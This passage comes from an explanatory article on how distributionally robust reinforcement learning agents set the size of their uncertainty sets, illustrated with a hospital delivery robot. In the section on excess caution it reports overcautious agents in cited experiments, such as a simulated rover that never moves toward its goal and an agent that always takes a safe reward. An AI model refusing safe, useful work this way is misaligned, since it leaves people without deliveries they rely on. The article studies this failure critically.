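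These results are encouraging, especially because they come from real records of changing conditions. But the method can correct for Fridays only if the robot records the day. If the cleaners are on holiday during the calibration weeks, the model will look accurate in the calibration data. Zhou and colleagues' guaranteed radius is also large. With trip times spread over a range of 100 seconds, 1,000 simulated scenarios and 90% confidence, one of its two terms alone is 4.3 seconds, about twice the radius needed to keep the robot out of the short corridor. In their experiments, they chose the radius by validation instead.

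### Moving the centre of the set

A set of distributions can need a large radius because it is centred in the wrong place. Dellaporta and colleagues give an example in which 20% of the training data are outliers. An ordinary Bayesian set needed a radius of 0.42 nats, measured by KL divergence, to include the true distribution. At that radius it also included an implausible distribution, only 0.17 nats from the centre, whose average was too high.

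They fit the model with a method less sensitive to outliers and measure distance by the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions under two distributions and takes the largest difference. By this measure, the true distribution was 0.55 from the centre of the set and the implausible one was 0.65, so the set could include the true distribution and exclude the implausible one. Unlike a KL set, it can include distributions that give positive probability to outcomes with zero probability under the model.

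In one test, a shop used 20 past records of demand to decide how much stock to order. It lost 8 for each unit of unmet demand and 3 for each unsold unit. Demand clustered around two levels, but the model assumed one. The ordinary Bayesian sets were centred between the two levels and needed very large radii, which led to poor decisions. The new sets did much better, although sets centred on the raw data, with no model, did about as well. In a separate test with a correct model and clean data, the ordinary sets did best, so protection against misspecification worsened results when there was no misspecification.

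### Disagreement between learned models

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and be cautious where their predictions differ. *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021) uses a group of neural networks that each estimate rewards. The agent repeatedly draws N reward estimates and improves its policy against the k worst. If one action always earned the same reward in training, the networks give similar estimates for it, and the agent falls back on that action when their estimates for the others differ.

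Later methods vary their caution from situation to situation. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds sets that make an agent conservative where it has little data and responsive where it has plenty. *UNIQ* (2026) becomes more pessimistic in situations where uncertainty is well above a threshold taken from held-out data. It also subtracts κ times the networks' disagreement from its estimate of future reward. The researchers still choose κ separately for each task.

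Disagreement among models is a useful sign that an agent is in an unfamiliar situation. It fails when the models all omit the same possibility. For example, networks trained on the original robot's records could give different predictions of how often parcels arrive late, but none would predict any damage.

### Known tolerances

An engineer may know how large an error can be without data from past trips. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees the diameter of the robot's wheels to within 2%. The robot estimates distance by counting wheel turns, so after 50 metres it could be off by a metre. If the model's own position error has a standard deviation of half a metre, a one-metre error is a shift of two standard deviations, which gives a KL radius of 2 nats. This radius would not shrink after a million trips, nor should it, because the wheels would be no more accurate than before.

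The designer can also list the alternative models instead of choosing a radius. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) takes this approach and plans for the worst model on the list. It argues that a ball around one model gives the designer too little control over which alternatives are included. For the robot, the list might contain a dry floor, a wet floor and a floor with a loose join. Anyone can read the list and look for missing cases, but lists, like tolerances, cover only the errors that somebody has thought of.

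### What too much caution loses

A large radius can leave an agent useless rather than just wasting some of its effort, so it may be a poor choice even when a missed hazard is much worse than a missed delivery. This happened in an experiment by Derman and colleagues, in which a simulated rover had to cross a 10 by 10 grid within 200 steps. Each move towards the goal had a small chance of ending the attempt in failure, which was set at 0.005 during training. For the robust agents, the researchers built the ambiguity set from 15 probabilities drawn from between 0 and 1.

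The robust agent never reached the goal in 100 attempts, even when the failure probability was 0.5%. It never failed either, because it avoided moving towards the goal. If the 15 probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest would be about 94% on average, so the agent would have been planning for almost certain failure on each move. At the real probability, a rover would have made 18 moves without failing 91% of the time.

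A second robust agent had the same kind of fixed set, plus a bonus for trying actions whose worst-case value was uncertain. It reached the goal and handled higher failure probabilities better than agents without a set. This shows that exploration can offset an oversized set, but it does not show that adjusting the set works.

Derman and colleagues tested an uncertainty set that changes with the data in a much smaller problem. The agent could take a safe reward of 0.14 or gamble on a reward of 1, and the chance of winning changed from 0.1% to 80%, then 10%, then 90%. The agent with a fixed set took the safe reward every time. If the four periods were equally long, always gambling would have earned about three times as much. The agent that updated its set also earned more than one that explored without planning for the worst.

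Too much caution can also prevent recovery. In a third test, the agents balanced a pole on a cart, and the researchers lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25 during training. The ordinary robust agent never regained its best performance, while the one with the exploration bonus did.

Gaskett (2003) tested an agent that valued every action by the worst result it could lead to. Cohen and Hutter cite the experiment as evidence that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good. A milder version assumed that the worst action would follow only with some probability at each later step. With a probability of one half, the agent was still about as pessimistic, though it sometimes reached its goal.

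These were simulations with modest losses, and refusing to move is sometimes correct. But a hospital would not keep a robot that never delivered anything. The staff would probably lower its radius until it made deliveries, so an excessive setting may not last.

### A setting people can check, or one that adapts

The best argument for an explicit setting is that people can examine it before anything goes wrong. They can judge it better by its consequences than by a bare number such as 0.5. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) suggests judging each decision by its expected cost under the nominal model and by its sensitivity, which is how fast the worst-case cost rises as the uncertainty set grows.

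Suppose the robot can also go through the lobby, which takes 95 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 15. The short corridor takes 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5. With a KL radius of ε, the worst-case averages are

lobby: 95 + 15√(2ε)

short corridor: 100 + 5√(2ε)

The lobby is better until ε reaches 0.125 nats, when both routes come to 102.5 seconds. The designer can therefore ask a porter whether the average trip through the lobby could really be 7.5 seconds longer than the model predicts, instead of having to judge whether 0.125 nats is reasonable.

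Supporters of learned settings can reply that no single value suits every task. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained three simulated walking robots with an adjustable level of pessimism. The best fixed levels for the three were 0.86, 0.53 and 0.34. Giving each robot its own best level worked considerably better than any level shared by all three, and nearly as well as a system that adjusted its pessimism as it learned. But a designer would have to find a separate value for each robot, and a robot that works for years in a changing hospital would need new values from time to time.

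A learned setting can inherit the errors it is supposed to guard against. Jesawada and colleagues, for example, gave their robot arm a radius that shrinks as the learned model's prediction nears the goal. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will lead straight to the goal, the radius for that action falls almost to zero, leaving the arm almost unprotected against the model's error. Scaling up a radius of this kind drove the DR-FREE rover into an obstacle.

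Learned settings still depend on choices people make, such as τ, κ or a target of 90% coverage. A coverage target is some progress, since a hospital manager can discuss 90% coverage more easily than 0.5 nats. It seems reasonable to let an agent widen its set for a particular hazard on its own, but to require a person's approval before it narrows the set below a known tolerance.

To decide between explicit and learned settings, researchers would need to hold out whole conditions, not just individual trips. For example, they could calibrate a robot on dry floors and test it on wet ones. An engineer and a learning system would each fix their settings, or the rule for changing them, before the test. The researchers would then measure how often each set of distributions included the true one, how much harm each robot did, and how many safe deliveries it refused.

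This would take many conditions, because a thousand trips on the same wet floor are evidence about only one. Even with no misses, a method would have to be tested in 29 independently chosen conditions to show with 95% confidence that it covers at least 90% of such conditions. If the learned sets usually widened before the damage began, that would be a strong reason to let agents adjust their own caution. If the sets stayed narrow on wet floors because the dry-floor data had looked so good, the engineer's fixed margin would be the safer choice, even if it caused some unnecessary detours.
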